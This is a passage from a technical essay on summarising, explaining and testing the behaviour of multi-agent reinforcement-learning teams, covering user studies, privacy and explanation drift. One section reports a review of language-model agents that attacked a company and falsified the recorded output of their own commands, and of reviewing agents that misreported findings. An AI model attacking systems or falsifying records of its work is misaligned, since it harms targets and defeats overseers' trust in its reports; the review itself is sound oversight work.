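With values of 0.4 and 0.6, the same two descriptions fit a team that never jams and a team that jams in as many as 40% of cases.

An individual explanation that mentions the partner, such as "robot 1 crossed because robot 2 was waiting", preserves one row of the table. A reader could recover the whole table from enough of these explanations if the decisions were picked at random, but picking them for their importance would give the wrong frequencies. The table could also have up to 19,683 rows with nine robots and three tasks each. A summary of joint behaviour is the better starting point for questions about who does what with whom.

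### Behaviour that a summary leaves out

A summary that reports only the most frequent row of that table is wrong about 60% of cases. Adding the other two rows solves this, but no summary has room for everything, and the behaviour it leaves out tends to be both rare and low-scoring. Suppose that in 2% of episodes one robot parks in front of a fire exit. The designer attached no reward to the exit, so the importance score is zero, and the behaviour is too rare to be among the three most frequent plans. Recording more episodes won't bring it into the summary, because its frequency and score will stay the same.

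An average can hide an unusual robot as well as an unusual episode. If eight robots give way in 95% of encounters and the ninth in only 15%, the team average is 86%, which describes none of the nine. Reporting the lowest and highest values beside the average would reveal the exception.

A random sample of episodes can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of episodes, a random sample of $n$ episodes includes it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The blocked fire exit occurs in 2% of episodes, so the probability that a sample of 50 includes it is $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%.

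| Share of episodes with the behaviour | 20 episodes | 50 episodes | 150 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 78% |
| 2% | 33% | 64% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | over 99% |

These are upper limits, because a viewer also has to notice the behaviour. If people spot the parked robot in only 70% of the episodes that contain it, the chance of finding it in 50 episodes falls from 64% to 51%. Finding nothing in 50 episodes also doesn't rule a behaviour out, because one that occurs in 5.8% of episodes still has a 5% chance of being absent from all 50.

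### Experiments that combined the two

Researchers have tested summaries and individual explanations together mainly with single agents. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned from the ordinary game score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. They divided 133 people into four groups. Two groups saw five clips of important moments, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and the other two saw five clips of random moments. One group in each pair saw the clips with saliency maps overlaid in green.

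No group received individual explanations alone. Huber and colleagues point out that such a group is impossible, because someone has to choose which moments to explain, and that choice already shapes the viewer's overall picture of the agent.

People first picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose the better player each time.

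| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Important clips | Important clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.50 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| Correct choices of the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

The choice of clips clearly affected the object scores, with or without maps. Important clips were significantly better for choosing the better agent only when neither group had maps. The maps made no significant difference in any of nine tests. Two tests came close, with p-values of 0.062 and 0.088, but about one test in ten would fall below 0.1 by chance if the maps had no effect.

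Fewer than a third of the reasons people gave for their answers mentioned the maps. Flickering colours on a moving video may be hard to read. Among the 17 people with some training in AI who watched the videos, those who saw maps did better at choosing between agents, but each group had only four or five such people. Maps may be more useful to developers than to the public, but a larger study would have to test this.

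Septon and colleagues replaced the maps with reward decomposition, which splits an action value into the parts that come from different rewards. The agent learns a separate value $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$, and chooses its action by their sum:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

At the aisle, robot A's value for going would split into $5(1-q)$ for getting through and $-10q$ for a jam, where $q$ is the probability that B goes. These parts are 4.5 and −1 at $q=0.1$, and 2 and −6 at $q=0.6$. A bar chart of them would show at once that the risk of a jam has made going a bad choice. However, engineers have to build the separate values into the agent before training, and the chart will be out of date whenever the agent's estimates are.

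In Septon and colleagues' experiments, 127 people had to work out the priorities of four highway drivers, and 159 did the same for three Pac-Man agents. For example, they judged whether a driver gave more weight to speed or to keeping to the right-hand lane. The researchers again compared important moments with random ones, each with and without reward bars as the individual explanation. The bars significantly improved people's answers in both settings. Selecting important moments helped only in Pac-Man, and only for people who saw no bars. Overall, people who saw the bars with important moments did no better than people who saw them with random moments.

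The combination seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close together. For a driver that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw both forms answered correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw the bars and random moments, 26% for important clips alone and 18% for random clips alone. But the margins of error for the two best groups overlap widely. In the similar Pac-Man case, even the best groups reached only about 31%, roughly what guessing among the three possible answers would give.

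The task also favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because the bars show almost exactly what people had to find out. People who saw bars also got still images while the others got videos, so the groups differed in more than whether they saw bars. Those who saw bars gave better answers but were no more satisfied than those who saw video summaries, which is a good reason to be careful with studies that only ask people for their opinion.

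In *CausalXRL* (2026), people rated a graph of the causes behind the agents' overall behaviour and smaller causal models that explained it locally. The local models scored higher for understanding (4.63 against 4.50), satisfaction (4.50 against 4.00) and containing enough information (4.38 against 3.75). The overall graph didn't show how strongly each cause acted, so its lower scores may reflect that omission more than its scope. All the averages are multiples of an eighth, so there may have been as few as eight people. With eight, the largest difference would be five points added across the whole group.

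For teams, Boggess and colleagues found that both summaries and answers to queries helped people, but they tested the two in separate studies, so their results don't show which helps more or whether people benefit from having both. The single-agent experiments suggest that the answer depends on the task. Reward bars helped people infer an agent's priorities, but these experiments didn't test whether people could work out how several agents divide their work.

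### What different readers need

An operator supervising a running team has to decide whether to step in before something goes wrong, and an explanation of a past decision may not cover the next situation. For this reason, *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) uses policy summaries for a person who can stop an autonomous agent when she expects it to perform badly. It also develops new criteria for what these summaries should include. In a warehouse, the operator would need to see the situations in which the robots tend to jam, even if they handle most of the shift well.

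Developers often start from a single failure. *STACHE* (2025) gives the example of a taxi agent that generally performs well but suddenly turns into a wall. An overview of its good driving would not explain this. The paper's method shows how stable a decision is and what would change it. To measure stability, it finds the nearby states in which the agent would still take the same action. A developer can then tell whether the fault affects one odd situation or a whole class of them. In a team, however, this set of states has the same limitation as a saliency map, because it stays the same if only a partner changes.

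After fixing the fault, the developer needs to know what else the update changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies ways to show this. People gave feedback to an agent in a small grid world and then assessed its updated policies. Someone who already knows the old summary can save time by looking only at the differences.

Answers to general queries can mislead an investigator who wants to know what happened in one particular run. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the query answers in Boggess and colleagues' earlier work look like explanations of particular decisions but describe likely paths. For example, "Robot 1 doesn't usually enter the aisle until robot 2 has left" may be true and still be the wrong explanation for a particular collision. The investigator needs the recorded episode and the checkpoints from that time.

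### When an explanation exposes somebody else

People affected by a decision usually want to know about their own case. In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) show why explaining it is delicate when the outcome also depends on other people. In one example, a ride-sharing program puts Bob in a taxi with Alice and drops her off first, and Bob wants to know why. The program could tell him that Alice's stop is on his way and adds only 5 minutes, that he saves $10, that dropping him first would cost Alice 15 minutes, or that Alice teaches at 8 am and would be late. The last answer may be the most convincing, but it reveals something about Alice's life that she may not want him to know.

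Kraus and colleagues use a timetable as their second example. Bob and Alice must each teach for four hours in the same classroom, at different times. Bob can't teach before 9 am or after 4 pm, and Alice can't teach after 2 pm. Both would prefer the middle of the day. The program gives Alice 8 am to 12 pm and Bob 12 pm to 4 pm, although Bob would rather finish by 3 pm. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the program should tell Bob that he has the late hour because Alice can't work then, and whether it matters if the two are friends.

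Sometimes the program can avoid the problem by using only what the person already knows. Suppose the classroom is open from 8 am to 4 pm and each teacher needs four hours without a break. The two blocks then fill the whole day, so somebody has to start at 8 am. Bob can't, so he gets the second block. This fully explains Bob's timetable without mentioning Alice's limits.

Follow-up questions can reveal what a careful explanation leaves out. If Bob can ask whether the taxi would still have dropped Alice off first if the trip had started at another time, he learns something about her schedule from each answer. Six well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find her starting time among the 48 five-minute marks between 8 am and 12 pm, because six answers can distinguish 64 possibilities. A program that answers individual questions therefore has to keep track of what its answers reveal in combination.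 The same applies to robots that belong to different companies, where an explanation such as "A waited because B had an urgent delivery" could reveal something about a competitor's orders.

A summary reveals less about each person when it covers many people, but a summary of two people hides little. If Bob knows his own fare and the average of his and Alice's, he can calculate hers. A general rule can also reveal something about her. If Bob is told that the program first drops off whoever would otherwise be late, and it dropped Alice off first, he knows that she was in a hurry.

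Kraus and colleagues also note that adding agents adds irrelevant information, so the program has to select what matters to each user. They propose generating several explanations and choosing the one likely to satisfy the user most. However, the most satisfying explanation may be true without being the reason for the decision. For example, "You save $10" may please Bob more than the actual reason the program put him in that taxi. To prevent this, engineers could first discard every statement that had no influence on the decision and let the program choose only among the rest.

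### Between totals and single records

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dealt with far more material than a person could read in five hours. Two reviewers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined an incident in which language-model agents at OpenAI had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Reading the roughly 63,000 messages alone, at 20 seconds each, would take 350 hours. The reviewers also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

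The reviewers first used a program to sort the messages into types, such as questions, results and shared ideas, by looking for patterns in the text. They then plotted how many of each type the agents sent per hour. They also had a language model search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, one at a time. The model marked relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.

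To examine the individual records behind these results, other language-model agents read the highest-rated entries for each behaviour and a random selection that included every subcategory. The reviewers then read some of the records themselves. Follow-up reading also turned up agents that had falsified the recorded output of their own commands, which an early search for deception had missed, so the reviewers ran a new search for this behaviour and found at least 96 cases.

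The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so it contained the kind of activity that OpenAI already knew about. A random sample of 100 messages from the agents' message board showed how much was missing. The reviewers tried to trace each message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, but of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three.

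Three out of 15 is 20%, but with so few messages the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. A more thorough search by OpenAI later found six of the 15 authors, which made the plausible range wider, from 16% to 68%. OpenAI then took a larger sample of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which confirmed that the selected transcripts contained only a minority of the activity.

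OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts that it had chosen with a simple search for use of the message board. When METR repeated the test on this larger collection, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a likely author for nearly all the others. The test could reveal missing transcripts because it sampled messages from a separate, more complete record, rather than sampling from the first 285 transcripts.

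The summaries needed checking too. One language-model agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers checked what they could by hand, but had to rely considerably on these agents. Teams of small simulated robots are much simpler, but the same errors can occur whenever a program both selects the evidence and writes the summary.

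### A summary first, then details and a random check

For most readers, the best approach is to start with a summary, add individual explanations when somebody asks for them, and use a random sample to find out what the summary missed. Engineers can do this in five steps:

1. Record many episodes from one set of checkpoints, and keep the complete record.
2. Summarise what the agents do together. State how often each plan occurs, what share of the episodes the listed plans cover, and how much the individual agents differ.
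3. Let the reader choose which decisions to examine, and explain those individually. ASQ-IT, the system in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), supports this kind of interaction with visual demonstrations of an agent's behaviour.
4. Watch a random sample of whole episodes and note any behaviour that the summary doesn't cover.
5. Search the complete record for that behaviour, count how often it occurs, and add it to the summary if it matters to the reader.

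With the nine robots, reading a summary of ten decisions takes 200 seconds, and reading five further explanations takes 100. Replaying a random sample of 50 episodes at two steps per second takes another 2,500 seconds. The total is about 47 minutes, compared with five hours to read every explanation from a single episode. An operator needs only the summary during a shift, and the engineers can watch the sample beforehand.

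Engineers are more likely to catch rare behaviour if they sample more heavily from the episodes that the summary covers worst. Suppose the listed plans cover 80% of episodes, and robots block the fire exit in 2% of all episodes, all of them among the other 20%. The behaviour then occurs in 10% of the remainder, so 50 random episodes from the remainder would have an over 99% chance of including it, compared with 64% for 50 from the whole record. But a robot may also block the exit during an episode that otherwise follows a common plan, and a sample taken only from the remainder would never show this. Engineers can cover both cases by splitting the sample. Twenty-five episodes from the remainder have a 93% chance of including the behaviour if it occurs only there, and 25 from the whole record have a 40% chance of including it wherever it occurs.

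## Testing an explanation and deciding when to replace it

Engineers can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts decisions the agents have not yet made, whether people who read it predict the agents' decisions better than people who don't, and whether readers like it. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats these as separate research questions, but most work covers only some of them. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) write in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often don't involve people, and those who do usually ask for their opinions.

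### Predictions, readers and ratings

For a prediction test, engineers write down what the explanation implies for new situations, run the agents and count the correct predictions. They also need a baseline. If robot A goes in 90% of encounters at the aisle, the guess "A always goes" is right in 90% of them, so an explanation that scores 92% adds little. Engineers should also score the robots together, because an explanation that is right about each of two robots in 90% of encounters may be right about both in only 80%.

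The test has to match the kind of explanation. Beechey and Şimşek distinguish explanations of how an agent acts, what its actions lead to, and what returns it expects. "A goes because going earns more" covers both A's action and its result. If B starts going more often and A has not yet adapted, A still goes as the explanation says, but going no longer earns it more.

In a reader test, one group of people gets the explanation, a second group gets only recordings, and both predict what the agents will do in new situations. Gyevnar and Towers point out that predicting the next action is easy to check but may also be easy to guess, and that it reveals little about tasks that take hundreds of actions. They also discuss measuring how well people and agents work together, but a team can score well without any explanation, so the second group is essential. An explanation made up of 500 accurate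 rules, for example, can pass the prediction test but fail the reader test because nobody can keep all the rules in mind.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared people's answers with their opinions. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people then saw four kinds of explanation and tried to identify the agent's goal each time. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

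| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next action almost as highly as the video, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on that description, they were right only 21% of the time. The reward chart got the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. Each person answered only four questions per method, which makes it hard to detect a link between one person's ratings and accuracy, but the averages for the four methods don't have this problem.

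Ratings are even less reliable when agents keep learning. "B nearly always waits" is just as clear and plausible after B has changed, and a reader who hasn't seen B's recent behaviour can't tell that it is now false. Wai and colleagues asked participants in their MEASE study whether the explanations contained accurate information, but participants could judge this only from the games they had just watched. Ratings can show whether people are willing to use an explanation, but not whether it is true or helps anyone predict the agents.

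### Running a summary as a strategy

Wai and colleagues also tested MEASE without human judges. MEASE condenses recorded episodes into a timed list of actions that several agents share. In ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, the researchers had the agents follow such a list instead of their trained policies. They then altered the list in three ways to see which actions mattered.

| What the agents followed | Episodes won | Average reward |
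|---|---|---|
| Trained policies | 93.7% | 19.53 |
| Summary | 93.2% | 19.59 |
| Summary with "west, north" instead of "south, north" at step 4 | 88.1% | 19.26 |
| Summary with "north, west" instead of "west" at step 8 | 69.9% | 18.03 |
| Summary without the spreading moves | 19.8% | 14.30 |

The summary's win rate (93.2%) was almost as high as the policies' (93.7%), and the difference is well within the reported variation. (The paper describes this as 93% of the original performance, but it is more than 99%.) The summary therefore kept enough of the plan to win, and spreading out was essential to that plan.

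However, a fixed list can win without capturing what the agents respond to. The moves match the short tank battle, which Wai and colleagues classify as having little randomness. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) explain in *SMACv2* that if the starting position and the results of all actions are always the same, some fixed sequence of actions is optimal, and the agents don't need to observe anything. They tested this on an older set of StarCraft battles by training agents that knew only the time step and their own ID number. These agents won as often as agents with full observations in several battles, and they failed to learn a good policy at all in only four.

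Suppose B always leaves the aisle at step 6, and A has learned to wait until the aisle is empty. The script "wait six steps, then go" succeeds every time, even though A's decision depends on what it sees, not the time. If B is three steps late, the trained A waits longer, but a robot following the script drives into B. Engineers can reveal this difference by varying the starting positions or delaying a partner. Two of Wai and colleagues' other tasks place objects at random, so running the summaries on those tasks would be a harder test.

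Winning also doesn't prove that the summary matches the agents' behaviour, because different strategies can win the same battle. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) therefore measures separately how well rules match a policy and how well they perform. Results from the altered summaries may not apply to the trained agents either, because a script doesn't adjust after a bad move at step 4, while trained agents might recover. The fall to 19.8% shows how much the script depends on spreading out, but the trained policies may depend on it less. To measure how much they do, engineers could override only the spreading moves and let the policies choose all the others.

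The test also can't detect when a summary is out of date. Wai and colleagues froze the policies before recording them, and the script replaces every agent's policy. If the team had since learned a different strategy, the script would still win 93.2% of episodes as long as the task and the opponent stayed the same. A prediction test on the current team would reveal the change. Engineers could also let one agent follow the script while its partners use their latest policies.

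### Two studies of classifiers

Two studies from 2026 measured how quickly explanations fail when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, keeps changing. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) examines explanations such as "The bank would have approved your loan if your income had been €3,000 higher." Concept drift means that the pattern a classifier has to learn changes over time. As the classifier adapts, the higher income may no longer be enough for approval.

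The researchers used three artificial data streams with gradual drift. They trained each classifier on 1,000 cases, generated counterfactuals, and updated the classifier on 2,000 further cases. They then counted how many of the original counterfactuals still led to the intended result, leaving out people who would by then have got that result without changing anything.

| Data stream | Still valid with logistic regression | Still valid with a decision tree |
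|---|---|---|
| Rotating Hyperplane | 29% | 35% |
| Sine | 75% | 71% |
| SEA | 100% | 99% |

These counterfactuals came from RobX, a method designed to produce explanations that stay valid when the model changes. Most of them still failed on Rotating Hyperplane, where the boundary between the two categories keeps turning. With the decision tree, the result also varied greatly between the five repetitions.

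Kostrzewa and colleagues then tried to repair the counterfactuals instead of replacing them. Whenever the classifier's probability for the promised result fell below 60%, their program moved the counterfactual $x'$ a small step:

$$x' \leftarrow x' + 0.05\,\frac{2\hat u+\hat r}{\lVert 2\hat u+\hat r\rVert}$$

In the simpler version, $\hat u$ points towards recent cases that got the desired result, and $\hat r$ points back to the person's original situation, so that the person doesn't have to change more than necessary. This version kept 99–100% of the counterfactuals valid. On Rotating Hyperplane with the decision tree, 200 rounds of repairs took 2.4 seconds, while generating new explanations once with RobX took 8.4 seconds.

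But picking the nearest case with the desired result, eight times during the stream, took less than 0.05 seconds. The resulting explanations were also 100% valid at the end and required smaller changes, although the cases picked were usually less typical of those that got the desired result. Repair is therefore most useful when an explanation also has to be realistic. Repair doesn't help somebody who has already acted on the original advice.

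In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) used real card transactions and a program that detects fraud by looking for unusual cases. Ozechi trained the program on the earliest 60% of the transactions and divided the rest into four consecutive periods of 59,054 each. Between 54% and 70% of the features had a significantly different distribution in the later periods, but Ozechi found no evidence that the relationship between the features and fraud had changed.

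To measure faithfulness, Ozechi replaced the five features that an explanation ranked highest with typical values and recorded how much the model's score changed. Ozechi then applied explanations from the original model to updated models and compared them with fresh explanations from those models. In the four periods, replacing the features chosen by the old explanations had 75%, 72%, 77% and 72% of the effect of replacing those chosen by the fresh ones. This was still about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing five random features. The old explanations were therefore roughly a quarter less faithful than fresh ones, but this gap did not grow over time.

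The result covers only one dataset, one detector and one explanation method. It is also unclear how much the updated models differed from the original. Ozechi trained each of them on a single period according to the paper's methods section, but on all the data up to that point according to the results section. In the second case, even the last model would share 60% of its training data with the original, which would help old explanations stay relevant.

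The two studies suggest that no fixed replacement schedule will suit every explanation. Many counterfactuals failed when the relationship between inputs and outcomes kept changing, while the fraud explanations lost a stable share of their faithfulness when mainly the inputs changed. Having a learning partner is closer to the first case, because the partner's learning changes what an agent's actions lead to.

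Both studies nevertheless test explanations less severely than a team of agents that adapt to each other would. The Rotating Hyperplane turns in the same way whatever the classifier does. Real fraudsters react to detectors, but those in a recorded dataset can't react to Ozechi's. The robots at the aisle react to each other, so an explanation can fail suddenly or become true again later. A classifier's counterfactual is also easy to check, because it takes only one run of the current model. To check what would have happened if robot A had gone, engineers also have to simulate robot B and everything the robots do afterwards.

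### A rule for replacing an explanation

Suppose an explanation predicted 90% of the robots' decisions when engineers issued it. Later, they pick one decision at random from each of 200 new episodes, and the explanation predicts 78% of them. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{200}}\approx0.057$$

or about 6 percentage points, which gives a range of 72–84%. The original 90% is well outside it, so the engineers should replace the explanation. The original figure is uncertain too, but if it also came from 200 independent decisions, the margin for the difference is about 7 points, still less than the drop of 12.

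With enough data, however, even a trivial drop exceeds the margin. For 10,000 decisions, the margin is only 0.6 points, so a fall from 90% to 89% would exceed it. Engineers should therefore also decide in advance what accuracy they need, for example 85%. They replace the explanation if the whole range is below 85%, keep it if the whole range is above, and collect more episodes if the range includes 85%. In the example, the whole range of 72–84% is below 85%, so they would replace the explanation.

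The calculation assumes that the 200 decisions are independent. If they come from ten episodes with 20 decisions each, they probably aren't. A broken wheel on robot B may make the explanation fail 20 times in one episode, but this is one piece of bad luck and not 20. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives a correction that also works here:

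$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

$SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $n$ is the number of decisions, $s_{i,c}$ is 1 if the explanation correctly predicted decision $i$ in episode $c$ and 0 if it didn't, and $\bar s$ is their average. The product is positive when the explanation was right about both decisions in a pair or wrong about both. If this happens more often within episodes than it would by chance, the sum is positive and the margin grows. If all episodes have length $m$ and the decisions within them have correlation $\rho$, the margin grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$.

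| Correlation within an episode | Margin for 78% | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | 72–84% |
| 0.1 | 9.8 points | 68–88% |
| 0.2 | 12.6 points | 65–91% |
| 1 | 25.7 points | 52–100% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the range includes 90%, so the same result no longer proves that the explanation has got worse. Even this corrected margin is unreliable with only ten episodes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that margins based on the normal distribution, including those with this correction, can fail for small samples. Recording more episodes helps much more than sampling more decisions from the same episodes.

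Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If an explanation is still as accurate as it was originally, a single test has about a 2.5% chance of producing a range entirely below the original accuracy. Over 20 weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Engineers can reduce this risk by confirming a bad result with a second set of episodes, and can warn readers in the meantime.

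A drop in accuracy may come from one part of a summary. If 12% of decisions are made in the aisle, and the explanation goes from always right to always wrong there, that change alone lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 78%. Checking each kind of decision separately would show that only the part about the aisle needs replacing. A large distance between old and new checkpoints is a good reason to run these tests early, but it doesn't by itself show which explanations have failed.

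### Checking whether the reason still holds

An explanation can keep predicting A's actions after the reason for them has gone, so engineers also have to check whether going is still better than waiting. Yang and Huang (2026), in *When Does Action Credit Need Updating?*, studied when such comparisons need new experiments. They worked with single agents that use software tools, such as a customer service program. If $c$ is the old difference in value between two actions and $\Delta c$ is the change in that difference, the same action is certain to stay better as long as

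$$|\Delta c|<|c|$$

In the aisle, going is worth 3.3 more than waiting when B goes in 10% of encounters. If B goes in 20%, the difference falls to 1.6. Going is still better, so the reason still holds, but the explanation needs the new number. At 30%, the difference has fallen by a total of 3.4, which makes waiting slightly better.

Yang and Huang estimate the change from old trajectories and allow for errors in both the old difference and the estimated change. Suppose the old difference is 3.3 with a margin of 0.5, and the estimated drop is 1.7 with a margin of 0.6. The difference was at least 2.8 and has fallen by at most 2.3, so the engineers can keep the old comparison. If the estimated drop is 2.5 instead, it could be as large as 3.1, which is more than 2.8. The engineers then subtract 2.5 from 3.3 to get a corrected difference of 0.8. If the margin on that difference is less than 0.8,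 they can use the corrected comparison. Otherwise, they have to run new simulations.

On 360 new test tasks, this procedure needed an average of 286 new tool steps, compared with 472 for a simpler rule based on the size of the old difference. The two made almost equally good choices. In an earlier set of tasks, small and moderate updates had hardly ever reversed which action was better. Only the agent's own policy changed in these experiments. In a team, the estimate also has to include the partners' old and new action probabilities, and agents adapting to each other may cause more reversals.

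### Testing with unfamiliar partners

A test with the usual partners can't show whether an explanation will hold with others. Engineers should repeat the prediction test with partners that A has never met, such as robots from other training runs, older checkpoints and simple hand-written programs. As with episodes, the number of partners matters more than the number of decisions, because a thousand encounters with one new partner are evidence about that partner only. An explanation that holds with ten randomly chosen partners could still fail with up to about 26% of the partners they were chosen from, because at that rate ten trials would include no failures about 5% of the time.

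If the explanation fails with new partners but still works with the old ones, engineers can narrow it instead of replacing it. "A goes because B waits" becomes "A goes because B waits, when both come from the same training run." Engineers should also check how the explanation failed. If A still goes but now jams, the description of its behaviour is correct and only the reason is wrong. If A behaves differently, the new partner has probably put A in situations the explanation doesn't cover.

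### What to record with each explanation

Ozechi recommends treating explanations as tied to the model that produced them. In a team, this means the models of all the agents, as well as the conditions in which they worked. A record for the aisle could look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation | A goes unless B is already in the aisle, because B nearly always gives way |
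| Checkpoint of every agent | A and B, both saved after update 40,000 |
| Date | 14 September 2026 |
| Partners | B from the same training run; the explanation failed with 4 of 10 unfamiliar partners |
| Conditions | Single-lane aisle, current rewards, B can't see A in time to react |
| Test result | 90% of 200 decisions, one from each of 200 episodes; always guessing "go" gets 70% |
| When to test again | After any change to a policy, partner, reward or layout, or if B starts to go more often |

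When engineers issue a new explanation, they should also show readers what has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* found that people who gave an agent feedback tended to assume that the feedback had improved it. They judged the updated policy more accurately when they saw the old and new versions side by side in situations chosen to highlight the differences.

The old explanation should stay on file, marked with the date it stopped being valid. Someone who asks in December why A went first on 20 September needs the explanation that was valid that day.
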